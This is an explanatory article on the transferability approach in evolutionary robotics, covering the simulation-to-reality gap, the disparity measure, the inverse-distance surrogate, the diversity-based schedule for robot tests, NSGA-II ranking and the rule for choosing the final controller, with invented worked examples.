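# The transferability approach: steering robot evolution away from behaviors that work only in simulation

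## What problem was the transferability approach meant to solve?

The transferability approach is a method for finding robot controllers in a partly wrong simulator without correcting its errors. A controller is the program that turns time or sensor readings into motor commands; in this work it is a set of numbers or a small neural network. A few runs on the physical robot supply data for a model that predicts transferability, which is how closely the real robot will reproduce a behavior computed in simulation. An optimization algorithm then looks for controllers that do the task well in simulation and have high predicted transferability.

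Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed the method at the Institute for Intelligent Systems and Robotics, part of Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris. They first published it in *Crossing the reality gap in evolutionary robotics by promoting transferable controllers* (2010), a paper for GECCO, a yearly conference on evolutionary computation. Koos's doctoral thesis, *L'approche par transférabilité* (2011), was also about the method. The full account, *The Transferability Approach* (2013), appeared in IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation, online in 2012 and in print in February 2013.

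### How evolution produces a controller

Evolutionary robotics designs robots and their controllers by variation and selection. Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary robotics*, describe the usual cycle. A program first generates a population of random candidates. Each candidate is a code, which for a walking robot might be a list of numbers setting how far and when each leg swings. The program translates the code into a controller, lets the robot run with it for a fixed time, and scores what the robot did. This score, called fitness, might be the distance walked in ten seconds. Candidates with high fitness become parents. To produce the next generation, the program copies their codes with small random changes (mutation) or mixes the codes of two parents (crossover). The cycle repeats until the program has used up its allowance of evaluations or some candidate is good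 enough.

Much of the appeal of an evolutionary algorithm is that nobody has to explain why a gait works, so it can tune a neural network whose inner workings nobody could have written down. But it needs a very large number of trials, because random changes make most offspring no better than their parents. In one experiment by the researchers who developed the transferability approach, a four-legged robot had a controller with only two adjustable numbers, and the algorithm kept a population of 40 for 200 generations, or about 8,000 evaluations. At ten seconds each, these would take 22 hours of uninterrupted walking on a physical robot, not counting the time to carry it back to the start. Because the algorithm is random, a fair test also needs several independent runs, and ten would take more than nine days. That was an easy problem, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of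 Reality Gap*, put the number of fitness evaluations in evolutionary robotics in the millions.

Physical robots cannot perform that many evaluations. Doncieux and colleagues consider a few hundred realistic, because physical trials can't be sped up and the hardware wears out and eventually breaks. So most researchers in the field compute fitness in a simulator, a program that calculates the robot's motion from equations of physics. A simulator can run faster than real time and in many copies at once, and falls don't damage a simulated robot.

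### The reality gap

The trouble comes when the winner of all this runs on the real machine. Controllers that do well in simulation often do badly there, and researchers in the field call this loss of performance the reality gap. Doncieux and colleagues list reports of it from small wheeled robots that avoid obstacles or find their way through mazes, and from walking robots. On the authors' four-legged robot, the best simulated walkers lost about two thirds of their distance. (Usage has since shifted a little: Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, reserve the term for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and call the loss of performance a "performance gap".)

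No simulator is exact, so some discrepancy is unavoidable. Optimization makes it much worse than the simulator's average error would suggest. Write the simulated fitness of a controller $x$ as

$$F_{\text{sim}}(x) = F_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x),$$

where $e(x)$ is the simulator's error for that controller. An algorithm that maximizes $F_{\text{sim}}$ selects for high real fitness and for large positive errors alike, since it sees only the sum. If a few controllers in a large search space happen to have an enormous $e(x)$, thousands of trials are a good way of finding them. The simulator may be quite accurate for a typical controller and still badly wrong about the one that wins.

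A simulation-only behavior scores well only because it exploits something the simulator models badly. In legged robots, many of these behaviors involve the foot's contact with the ground. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and a foot can stick, slip and lift off within a single step. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators stay fast by using simplified models instead, such as contact at single points or a spring and damper between two surfaces. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, a short introduction to the transferability approach, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) trace most of their quadruped's reality gap to problems of this kind. Their contact model was too coarse to reproduce slippage in detail, so any gait that depended on how a foot slid worked differently on the robot. The gap was larger for fast, unstable gaits than for slow, stable ones, because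 small errors grow in an unstable system.

Other exploits are cruder. Mouret and colleagues report that in many simulators, a robot that hits the ground bounces unrealistically high, which can be an easy way to cover distance. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe simulated robots that "explode", with parts tearing loose from their joints and the main body shooting off at high speed. If fitness is distance travelled, an exploding robot scores very well. A person watching the simulation would reject such a result at once, but a gait that depends on slightly wrong friction is harder to catch because it may look like ordinary walking.

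The problem persists today, and not only in robot evolution. In a survey of robot learning in general, Aljalbout and colleagues count the gap between simulation and reality among the field's most pressing challenges. They describe control policies that perform very well in simulation simply by exploiting modeling inaccuracies.

### Earlier answers

Researchers had tried several ways around the reality gap before 2010. *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) describes evolving the controller directly on the physical robot as the easiest solution, though this allows few evaluations and breaks parts. In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi proposed hiding whatever the simulator models badly under an "envelope of noise" so that no controller can exploit it. Others used measurements from the robot to improve the simulator, or had an algorithm do so automatically.

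Mouret and colleagues objected to the last two. Jakobi gave no general recipe for choosing what to make noisy and how, and the choice is far from obvious for a legged robot. Better simulators are slower, and when fluids are involved they are sometimes slower than the robot itself. Automatic correction can only adjust the physics the simulator already contains, so tuning a rigid-body simulator is unlikely to make it a good model of water or air. Mouret's team later built simulators around three different physics engines (the software libraries that compute the motion). Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that all of them had reality gaps and none brought a notable gain in accuracy.

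### The hypotheses behind the method

An experienced engineer regularly works with imperfect simulators and usually avoids problems. Mouret and colleagues attribute this to an intuitive sense of where the simulator is unreliable, which keeps the engineer from relying on anything it models badly. An evolutionary algorithm lacks this sense, and the transferability approach tries to supply it. Whether that can work depends on several claims about robots and simulators.

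A simulator can be accurate for some behaviors even if it is very inaccurate for others. Mouret and colleagues call this their fundamental hypothesis. They support it by noting that physicists have studied the motion of rigid bodies since the seventeenth century, and that engineers use the resulting knowledge to make good predictions. A robot is roughly a set of rigid bodies joined together, so as long as it moves in ways that fit this approximation, the simulation should not be far off.

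In their 2010 paper, Koos and colleagues hypothesized that the reality gap comes mainly from a conflict between efficiency in simulation and transferability, because the best simulated solutions often rely on phenomena that the simulator models badly. Their example was the most dynamic behaviors. If so, the gap is systematic, and searching harder in the same simulator will tend to widen it.

The method is useful only if some of the behaviors that the simulator models accurately are also good enough at the task. Accuracy alone is not sufficient, since a robot that stands still behaves almost identically in simulation and in reality but does not walk. Mouret and colleagues expected the best controllers on the real robot to be finely tuned, like the best ones in simulation, and saw no reason why the two should coincide. They therefore aimed for a controller that works well in both places, even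 if it is the best in neither.

Finally, learning where the simulator is inaccurate has to be easier than learning how to correct it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis give two reasons to think it is. First, some effects, such as air resistance in a simulator without aerodynamics, are very hard to add using data from perhaps 20 runs on a robot. Second, many of the behaviors that the simulator gets most wrong are easy to recognize. For example, if a simulated robot's body rises above a certain height, it has jumped in a way the real one cannot, so a single height threshold is enough to rule the behavior out. Predicting what the real robot would have done instead would require a correct model of the impact.

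In 2010 these were plausible hypotheses, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. If the simulator is wrong about every behavior, the search has no accurately simulated behaviors to steer toward. If the highest-scoring simulated behaviors already transfer well, the runs on the robot are wasted effort. If the task depends on physics that the simulator lacks, as swimming would in a simulator without water, none of the behaviors it simulates accurately will solve the task. Doncieux and colleagues, including Mouret, acknowledge that the approach can find only solutions that the simulator models accurately. How much this limits the approach depends on the robot, the task and the simulator together, so success on one robot is only weak evidence of success on another.

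### Two objectives at once

If efficiency and transferability do conflict, the search has to handle both. The authors therefore restated the problem as an optimization with two objectives:

$$\text{maximize } \{\, \text{fitness}(x),\ \text{transferability}(x) \,\}.$$

With one objective, any two candidates have an order: one is better, or they tie. With two, they may have none. Take four controllers for a walking robot, with invented figures:

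| Controller | Distance in simulation | Difference between simulated and real path |
|---|---|---|
| Gallop | 1,300 mm | 600 mm |
| Trot | 1,000 mm | 50 mm |
| Shuffle | 800 mm | 100 mm |
| Standing still | 0 mm | 0 mm |

The trot goes farther than the shuffle and also matches reality better, so there is no reason to keep the shuffle. The trot dominates the shuffle, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. We can't choose between the gallop and the trot from the figures alone, because the gallop goes farther and the trot matches reality better. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the non-dominated set, also called the Pareto front, which here consists of the gallop, the trot and standing still.

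An evolutionary algorithm that works with the non-dominated set keeps a range of compromises between the two objectives from one generation to the next, and the experimenter picks one at the end. Adding the objectives into a single score would instead require deciding how many millimeters of distance a given amount of accuracy is worth before anyone knows which compromises are possible.

Standing still belongs to the set for the same reason as the trot, though nobody wants that behavior. Accuracy matters here only to the extent that it makes the fitness believable. Mouret and colleagues likewise describe the method as essentially maximizing fitness under a constraint on transferability, and they say other algorithms for constrained problems could do the same job.

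Transferability is also much harder to measure than fitness. The simulator computes fitness in a moment, but measuring transferability takes a run on the physical robot. An evolutionary search would need that measurement for thousands of candidates, and researchers had turned to simulation to avoid running so many trials. Koos and colleagues therefore tested only a few controllers on the robot and used the results to estimate the mismatch for the rest.

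## How does it measure and predict the mismatch between simulation and reality?

The method tries to learn a transferability function, which Mouret and colleagues define as mapping a description of a controller to a score for how well the simulation matches reality for that controller. The function covers the whole search space, including the many controllers never run on the robot. The definition leaves open how to score the match and how to describe the controller.

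The transferability approach measures the mismatch as disparity, the difference between what a controller does in simulation and what it does on the robot. Low disparity means high transferability. Finding the exact disparity $D(x)$ of a controller $x$ requires a robot test, which is one run of that controller on the physical robot. For every other controller, the search uses a predicted disparity $\hat D(x)$ from a surrogate model, a fast predictor fitted to measurements from a few slow robot tests.

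The transferability function predicts how closely a controller's behavior in simulation matches its behavior on the real robot, not how well the robot will perform. A robot that stands still matches its simulation perfectly, however poorly it does the task. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the wider field, instead describes the function as a map from controller parameters to estimated performance on the real robot, which would make it a surrogate for fitness.

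### Scoring one controller

Suppose a controller runs once in the simulator and once on the robot, from the same starting position. For a legged robot, Mouret and colleagues say one could then compare the distance covered, the path of the center of mass, the angle of each joint over time, or the moments when each leg touches the ground. They think the best choice depends heavily on the task and the simulator.

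Comparing distances is simplest, but it can miss a lot. If the simulated robot walks 900 mm straight ahead and the real one ends up 900 mm away to the left, the distances agree perfectly. For their four-legged robot, the authors therefore compared whole paths:

$$D(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_{\text{sim}}(t) - p_{\text{real}}(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of time steps in the run, and $p_{\text{sim}}(t)$ is the 3D position of the simulated robot's center at step $t$. A motion capture system, which tracks the physical robot with cameras, measures the matching position $p_{\text{real}}(t)$. The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between the two points.

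In an invented run with three time steps, the simulated robot walks straight ahead and is 10, 20 and 30 cm from the start. The real robot is slower and drifts, so it is 10, 15 and 20 cm ahead and 0, 5 and 10 cm to the side. The squared distances between the two robots are 0, 25 + 25 = 50, and 100 + 100 = 200. The disparity is their sum, 250 square centimeters.

As Mouret and colleagues describe it, this measure is a sum over time steps, not a mean. In the example, the mean would be about 83. If all runs in an experiment have the same length and sampling rate, using the sum doesn't change how the controllers rank, because dividing by the number of time steps, $T$, would shrink every disparity by the same factor. The difference does matter when setting a cutoff for acceptable disparity or comparing values between experiments, because recording positions twice as often roughly doubles the sum.

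The authors' other test robot was a small wheeled machine in a T-maze, a corridor that ends in a junction where the robot has to turn left or right. It drives on a flat floor, so there is no height to compare and the formula needs only two axes. Writing $u$ and $v$ for the robot's coordinates on the floor,

$$D(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \big(u_{\text{sim}}(t) - u_{\text{real}}(t)\big)^2 + \big(v_{\text{sim}}(t) - v_{\text{real}}(t)\big)^2 \right].$$

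A raw sum of squares penalizes fast robots. If two real robots veer off course by the same small angle and one moves twice as fast, the faster one is twice as far from its simulated position at every moment. Its disparity is therefore four times as large, even though the error in direction is the same. Dividing by a quantity that grows with the square of the distance covered would cancel this effect.

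A sum over the path also gives more weight to the end of a run than to its beginning. When a robot veers steadily, its distance from the simulated path grows in proportion to time, and the second half of the run contributes about seven eighths of the total. A small error in the first step can therefore add more to the total than a large error in the last step.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar measure in use today, the offline replay error. To compute it, one records the commands that the real robot carried out, feeds them to the simulator, and averages the squared differences between the simulated and real states. Unlike disparity, it divides by $T$. For the quadruped, replaying commands and running the controller afresh give nearly the same result, because each motor follows a fixed sine wave and gets the same commands in simulation and reality. The maze robot's commands, however,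 are computed by a neural network from sensor readings. If the real robot drifts a little closer to a wall than the simulated one did, its sensors give different readings, the network issues different commands, and the two paths may separate further or come back together. Disparity includes these effects of feedback, which the replay error leaves out, so disparity is more relevant for predicting what a controller will do on the robot.

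A single robot test per controller cannot separate the simulator's error from ordinary variation between runs. If a foot happens to catch on the floor, the resulting difference counts as disparity even if the simulator is accurate for most runs. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes comparing a set of simulated runs with a set of real ones, using statistics that measure how much two samples differ. This is sounder, but it takes several real runs for each controller, and the experiments with the transferability approach had only 10 or 15 robot tests in total.

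Other common measures evaluate the simulator as a whole. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which Aljalbout and colleagues also describe, is the correlation between a set of controllers' scores in simulation and their scores on the robot. A high value means that improvements in simulation usually carry over to the robot. But the coefficient is a single number for the whole set, and an optimization algorithm choosing between a trot and a gallop needs a separate value for each.

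Some independent evidence suggests that simulation error depends on what the robot does. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* describes a 2019 study in which Collins and colleagues compared five physics engines with motion capture data, using an accumulated squared position error much like the one above. The engines modeled the robot's control and kinematics (the geometry of its motion) accurately but did worse when the robot interacted dynamically with objects.

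Because the quadruped's controller had only two adjustable numbers, Mouret and colleagues could check whether the exact choice of measure matters. They ran 5,500 controllers on the robot and interpolated the rest to get the transferability function for the entire search space. They mapped it twice, once using the difference in distance covered and once using the difference between paths. On both maps, one region of high simulated fitness transferred poorly, while much of another transferred well. For this robot, the cruder distance measure would probably have led the search to the same region.

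### Describing a behavior in a few numbers

Testing a controller on the robot measures only that controller's disparity. The surrogate estimates the disparity of an untested controller from its similarity to tested ones, so it needs a description of each controller as input.

The controller's parameters are the obvious inputs for predicting the mismatch, since they are already a list of numbers. Sometimes they would be enough. Mouret and colleagues point out that if the simulator is wrong about all high-frequency gaits, a threshold on a frequency parameter would identify them. Their two maps also used the control parameters as axes, and the regions were large and connected.

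Comparing controllers by their parameters works poorly when the controllers are more complicated. The relation between parameters and behavior is often so irregular that a tiny change in one number turns a walk into a fall, while a large change in another has no effect. In a neural network, swapping two inner neurons along with all their connections leaves the computation unchanged, but the list of weights may look completely different. A surrogate that compared weights would then treat two equivalent networks as dissimilar. Some evolutionary algorithms also change the network's structure, so two candidates may not even have the same number of weights.

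The transferability approach uses the simulated behavior instead. This requires no extra simulation, because the simulator already runs every candidate to compute its fitness. The surrogate then only has to estimate, from what the robot did in simulation, how far off the real robot is likely to be.

A full simulated path would be a very long input for a model with ten data points, so the authors reduced it to behavior features, a few numbers that summarize what the robot did. For the quadruped there were three:

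- the distance covered during the run
- the average height of the robot's center
- the robot's heading at the end of the run

The T-maze experiment used six features. Features have to be on a common scale before they can be compared. In another invented example, one simulated gait covers 900 mm at an average height of 100 mm and ends with a heading of 0.1 radians. A second covers 1,200 mm at an average height of 110 mm and ends at 1.5 radians, nearly a right angle to its starting direction. The raw differences are 300, 10 and 1.4. A distance computed from these would be almost exactly 300, so height and heading would have almost no effect on it. Dividing each difference by a plausible range for its feature, say 1,500 mm, 50 mm and 3.14 radians, gives 0.20, 0.20 and 0.45, and heading now counts most.

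With $b_k(x)$ for the $k$-th normalized feature of controller $x$ and $n$ for the number of features, the straight-line distance between two controllers is

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(b_k(x) - b_k(x')\big)^2}\,,$$

which is about 0.53 for the two gaits.

This feature distance is easy to confuse with disparity, because both measure how much two behaviors differ. They compare different things:

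| | Disparity | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | the simulated and real runs of one controller | the simulated runs of two controllers |
| Computed from | the path, step by step | a few summary numbers |
| Robot tests needed | one | none |
| Use | the quantity to predict | decides how much each earlier test counts |

The prediction assumes that controllers that behave similarly in simulation have similar disparities. If one low, steady shuffle transferred well, another should too. This is reasonable as long as the simulator's errors have physical causes that show up in the features. Constant bouncing, for instance, would show up in the robot's average height.

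But the features can miss what causes a disparity. Two simulated gaits may cover the same distance at the same average height and end with the same heading, while one lifts its feet cleanly and the other slides them along the floor. The simulator models sliding badly, so the gaits' real disparities could be far apart, but the surrogate predicts the same disparity for both because its inputs are identical. Telling them apart would require different features, and more robot tests wouldn't help. The features can also miss one big jump in a ten-second run, because it hardly changes the average height.

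The experimenter therefore uses knowledge of the simulator to choose the features, guessing which properties of a behavior are likely to indicate that the simulator gets it wrong. The method only removes the need to know in advance which behaviors those are.

*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes predicting the mismatch as essentially a matter of sorting behaviors into accurately and inaccurately simulated ones. The survey adds that small prediction errors often have little effect, since simulated performance mostly drives the search. That seems right. If the surrogate predicts a mismatch of 0.3 when the true value is 0.4, the search will hardly change, but if the true value is 2.0, the surrogate has let through a behavior that works only in simulation.

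### Predicting from the nearest tests

To turn a handful of measured disparities into a prediction, the authors chose inverse distance weighting. Donald Shepard published this technique in 1968 as a way to draw maps from scattered measurements. The prediction for a new controller is a weighted average of the known disparities, in which nearer controllers count more. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the controllers that have already run on the robot, then

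$$\hat D(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{d(x, x_i)^2}.$$

The exponent, called the power, is 2, so a tested controller twice as far away gets a quarter of the weight. When the new controller has the same features as a tested one, the formula would divide by zero, so the prediction is the tested controller's measured disparity.

Say two controllers have run on the robot, one with a disparity of 0.1 and the other with 2.0. A new controller is at feature distance 0.2 from the good one and 0.6 from the bad one. The weights are $1/0.2^2 = 25$ and $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.78$, so

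$$\hat D = \frac{25 \times 0.1 + 2.78 \times 2.0}{25 + 2.78} \approx 0.29.$$

The new controller is three times closer to the good one than to the other, so the good one gets nine times the weight and the prediction is much nearer to 0.1 than to 2.0. The power strongly affects the prediction, since the same data would give 0.58 with a power of 1 and 0.12 with a power of 4.

The formula has almost nothing to tune and works from the first robot test on, though after one test it predicts the same disparity for every controller, so it cannot distinguish between them. It also gives sensible predictions for controllers that resemble nothing tested so far. All the weights become nearly equal, and the prediction moves toward the plain average of the measured disparities, which is 1.05 in the example. When some tests have gone badly, they raise this average, so the formula predicts a somewhat higher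 disparity for unfamiliar behaviors.

The surrogate's prediction is a weighted average of measured mismatches, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The surrogate therefore never predicts that an untested controller will transfer better than the best tested one. If every controller tested so far has transferred badly, it predicts that all the others will too, including those that the simulator models perfectly. Only another robot test can reveal a region where controllers transfer better.

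Inverse distance weighting also counts every test separately, even when two tests give the same information. If we add a near-copy of the good controller to the example, also with disparity 0.1 and at distance 0.2, the prediction drops from 0.29 to 0.20, though the second test adds very little information. And because the prediction reproduces each measurement exactly, the model keeps the full error from any unlucky run on the robot.

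The power of 2 also has a more theoretical problem. If tests are spread evenly in a space with three or more features, the number of tests at a given distance grows with distance at least as fast as the weight of each one falls. With hundreds of tests, the distant ones would together outweigh the few close ones, and predictions would move toward the overall average, but ten tests are too few for this to happen.

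### Why not a more sophisticated predictor?

Mouret and colleagues say they chose inverse distance weighting because it is simple and efficient enough, and that any other regression or interpolation method could replace it.

Interpolation with radial basis functions puts a smooth bump at each tested controller and adds the bumps together. A common shape is $e^{-(d/\ell)^2}$, which is highest at the tested controller and falls with distance $d$. Solving a set of linear equations gives the bump heights that make the sum match every measured disparity. The experimenter chooses the width $\ell$, and with so few data points the prediction depends heavily on it. If the new controller in the same example lies on the line between the two tested ones, those two are 0.8 apart. A width of 0.5 then gives a predicted disparity of 0.43, while a width of 0.25 gives 0.06, which is lower than either measurement.

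Far from all the tests, every bump fades to zero, and so does the predicted disparity. This would be the worst possible default for this method, because zero disparity means perfect transferability, so the search would favor behaviors unlike any already tested. Adding a constant term to the sum fixes this, but it adds another number to choose or estimate from about ten measurements.

Kriging is a technique from mining geology that machine learning researchers call Gaussian process regression. It treats the unknown function as random, with values that are more strongly correlated at nearby points than at distant ones. It estimates from the data how quickly the correlation fades along each input, then computes the most plausible value at a new point. It can therefore give heading more weight than height if the data support it, whereas in inverse distance weighting the relative weights depend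 on how the inputs are normalized. Unlike inverse distance weighting, kriging also returns an uncertainty with each prediction, so an algorithm could distinguish a behavior that will probably transfer badly from one with too little nearby data to predict.

Kriging has to estimate a separate rate of fading for each input, using only the results of the robot tests. Mouret and colleagues report a limit of about 10 tests for the quadruped, and the 2018 survey reports 15 for the maze. For the quadruped, kriging must therefore estimate three rates from about ten disparities, and from only two or three early in the search, so the estimates could easily be wrong.

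This is a good but not decisive reason to choose something other than Kriging. An experimenter who fixes the rates by hand can get a Kriging prediction, with an uncertainty, from a single test. The fixed values would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the choice of 2 as the power. The quadruped experiments did use Kriging, in a comparison method that predicted fitness. Mouret and colleagues later listed the choice of approximation model among the things that needed more investigation.

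The right predictor also depends on the number of inputs. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) describes a six-legged robot's gait by recording which feet touch the ground at every time step. This produces a very long list of inputs, so the paper replaces Kriging with support vector regression, which handles such lists better.

None of these predictors, as used in the transferability approach, comes with a guarantee. For a related problem, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network on a finite set of data points to quantify the gap between a simple mathematical model of a system and a detailed simulator. They give formal guarantees for the entire state space, including states not in the data. Their data come from the detailed simulator, which they match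 closely to reality, so they aren't limited to ten or fifteen runs on a physical machine.

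## How does the search use that prediction to choose controllers?

The surrogate's predictions take almost no time to compute, so an evolutionary algorithm can score every candidate on both simulated fitness and predicted disparity. The algorithm must also choose which few candidates to test on the robot, because each test changes the predictions for all the others.

Before the first generation, one controller runs both in simulation and on the robot, which gives the surrogate its first measurement. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish between candidates, so the first choices depend on the other scores.

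### One generation, step by step

In the 2013 journal paper, a generation goes as follows:

1. The simulator runs every new candidate, and the program computes its fitness and behavior features from that run.
2. The surrogate predicts each candidate's disparity from the features.
3. The program computes each candidate's diversity, which is the distance in behavior features to the nearest controller that has already run on the robot.
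4. If one or more candidates reach a preset diversity threshold, one of them runs on the robot. If none does, the robot stays idle.
5. After a robot test, the program adds the measured disparity to the surrogate's data.
6. The evolutionary algorithm selects the better candidates and varies their codes to produce the next generation.

With $d$ for the feature distance and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the tested controllers, the diversity in step 3 is

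$$\text{diversity}(x) = \min_{i = 1, \dots, N} d(x, x_i).$$

Only step 4 needs the robot. The quadruped search used it about once every 20 generations.

Diversity also serves as a third objective, so the search in the journal paper is

$$\text{maximize } \{\, F_{\text{sim}}(x),\ -\hat D(x),\ \text{diversity}(x) \,\}.$$

A candidate can be tested on the robot only while it is in the population. Suppose a fairly slow gait is unlike anything tested so far. The surrogate can't predict a disparity below the lowest one measured, so the gait never appears to transfer especially well. If selection used only fitness and predicted disparity, the gait would probably be dropped before it was tested. Rewarding diversity keeps it in the population long enough for a test. The reward then disappears because the gait's distance to the nearest tested controller is zero, and its close neighbors have low diversity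 too.

For their six-legged robot, Koos and colleagues also used diversity as a third objective, but defined it as a candidate's average distance in control parameters from the rest of the current population. This keeps the population from settling too early on one kind of gait, but it doesn't steer the search toward behaviors the robot hasn't tried yet.

Suppose that a population late in a run includes six walking controllers, and that the diversity threshold is 0.5. Controller E is at distance 0.55 from the nearest tested controller, and the others are much closer, so E runs on the robot. The surrogate had predicted a disparity of 0.8 for E, but the measured value is 1.4. After this test, the invented scores are:

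| Controller | Fitness (mm) | Predicted disparity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,300 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| B | 1,130 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| C | 900 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| D | 850 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| E | 1,000 | 1.4 | 0 |
| F | 1,050 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

E ran on the robot because nothing like it had run there before, although it was neither the fastest candidate nor the one with the best prediction. This method uses most robot tests to learn about the simulator, and a test that goes badly is useful if it steers the search away from similar gaits.

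### When to use a robot test

The experimenter sets the diversity threshold by hand. If it is too low, the search will run tests on the robot in nearly every early generation, because random controllers behave very differently from each other. Most of those tests would be of controllers that selection is about to eliminate. If the threshold is too high, testing may stop while the surrogate's predictions still don't separate good gaits from bad ones.

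The threshold also loosely limits the number of tests. Any two controllers chosen this way are at least the threshold apart, and a bounded space can hold only a limited number of such points. With a single feature scaled from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.25, the search can test at most five controllers on the robot, however long it runs. With three such features, the limit is at least 125, since five positions along each axis form a 5 × 5 × 5 grid. The number actually tested depends on which parts of the space the population reaches.

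Near the end of a run, this spacing can prevent further tests on the robot. Once the population has converged on a promising gait that has already been tested on the robot, every member is too similar to that gait to qualify. This does no harm if similar gaits transfer equally well. But if the simulation is accurate for some of these gaits and inaccurate for others, the search can't tell which are which.

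The short introduction by Mouret and colleagues gives a different schedule for robot tests from the one in the journal paper. Every 20 generations, the individual that differs most from the rest of the population runs on the robot. This makes ten tests over 200 generations, so the experimenter knows the number in advance and has no diversity threshold to set. But because the individual is compared only with the current population, it may closely resemble a controller already tested on the robot, in which case the new test adds little.

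Mouret and colleagues also considered a simpler approach, doing all the robot tests before the search begins and leaving the surrogate unchanged afterwards. They preferred to spread the tests over the run because the population moves toward high fitness, so later tests improve the predictions for controllers that might be worth using. Koos and colleagues point out that the algorithm needs predictions only for the current population, so the surrogate doesn't have to be accurate across the whole search space. For the six-legged robot, they tested a random member of the population every 40 generations. They chose this rule because it was simple and unbiased, after other rules had brought no significant improvement in preliminary trials.

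### Ranking candidates on several objectives

Selection requires ranking candidates, but dominance does not rank those in the non-dominated set against each other. The quadruped search used NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II), which *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced for problems with multiple objectives.

NSGA-II first sorts the population into layers. The first layer is the non-dominated set. The second is the non-dominated set of the remaining candidates, and so on until every candidate has a rank. In the example, A, B, C and F form the first layer. D and E form the second, because F is better than D on all three objectives and B and F are both better than E. Before its robot test, E was also in the first layer, because its diversity of 0.55 was the highest.

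Within a layer, NSGA-II prefers candidates in sparsely populated areas, so that the population covers a wide range of compromises. It measures how isolated a candidate is by its crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the layer by that objective and divides the gap between the candidate's two neighbors by the objective's range. The crowding distance is the sum of the results. A candidate with the highest or lowest value on any objective gets an infinite crowding distance, so NSGA-II prefers it to candidates between the extremes.

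To choose parents, the algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates at random and takes the one with the better rank, or the less crowded one if the ranks are equal. Crossover and mutation then produce as many offspring as there are members of the population. NSGA-II ranks parents and offspring together and fills the next population layer by layer, using crowding distance to choose from the last layer if it doesn't fit completely. With a population of 40, it keeps the best 40 of 80 parents and offspring, so a good controller isn't lost just because its offspring are worse.

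In the transferability approach, a parent's scores may change between generations. Its simulated fitness stays the same, but every robot test can alter its predicted disparity and lower its diversity. The algorithm therefore has to update the parent's predictions before comparing it with its offspring, or their scores would come from different surrogates. A gait predicted to transfer well for fifty generations can drop several layers in the ranking after a similar gait transfers poorly in one robot test.

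The ranking doesn't account for which compromise the experimenter will want. If the six controllers in the example were three parents and three offspring, only three could stay. Within the first layer, A has the highest fitness, C the lowest disparity and B the lowest diversity, so all three have infinite crowding distances and the search discards F. But many experimenters would prefer F to any of the others, because it covers 1,050 mm with a disparity of only 0.2. A population of 40 makes such losses less likely.

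According to *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024), NSGA-II efficiently finds the full non-dominated set of a very simple test problem with two objectives, but needs at least exponential time with three or more, even if the population is several times as large as that set. This weakness is relevant here because the search has three objectives (fitness, disparity and diversity). The likely cause is the crowding distance, which sums the gaps between a candidate's neighbors on each objective. On a front with two objectives, candidates that are neighbors on one objective are also neighbors on the other, because one score rises as the other falls. With three objectives, two candidates with almost the same fitness may be far apart in disparity and diversity, so the sum is a poor measure of how isolated a candidate is.

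*Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) extends the result to a second test problem and lists several algorithms with other tie-breaking rules that don't have this weakness. These proofs are about covering an entire non-dominated set, but the transferability approach needs only one good controller from it. The proofs are a good reason to use a newer tie-breaking rule in a new implementation, but they don't show that the original searches went wrong.

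### Choosing the final controller

At the end of a run, the experimenter must choose one controller from a set of compromises. Diversity no longer matters, since being unlike the tested controllers doesn't make a robot walk better. The journal paper's rule first discards every candidate whose predicted disparity is above a fixed disparity threshold. It then takes the remaining candidate nearest the ideal point, an imaginary controller that combines the best fitness in the set with the lowest disparity.

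With a disparity threshold of 1, the rule discards A. The non-dominated candidates B, F and C remain, and the ideal point has a fitness of 1,130 mm and a disparity of 0.1. Since millimeters and disparity aren't comparable, the example divides each difference by the range of that score among the three candidates, which is 230 mm for fitness and 0.5 for disparity:

| Controller | Fitness below ideal, scaled | Disparity above ideal, scaled | Distance to ideal point |
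|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 / 230 = 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 1.00 |
| F | 80 / 230 = 0.35 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 230 / 230 = 1 | 0 / 0.5 = 0 | 1.00 |

F is the nearest. The scaling was chosen for this example, and the result depends on it. Without scaling, B would win easily, because 80 mm would far outweigh half a unit of disparity. B would also win if the ideal point and the ranges came from all four non-dominated candidates, including A, because A's very fast and very inaccurate gait would make the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 look negligible.

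In their short introduction, Mouret and colleagues describe a simpler rule: choose the fittest candidate that is transferable enough. With the same numbers, this rule selects B. It needs no ideal point or scaling, but it tends to pick a controller close to the transferability limit, where an error in the surrogate's prediction matters most.

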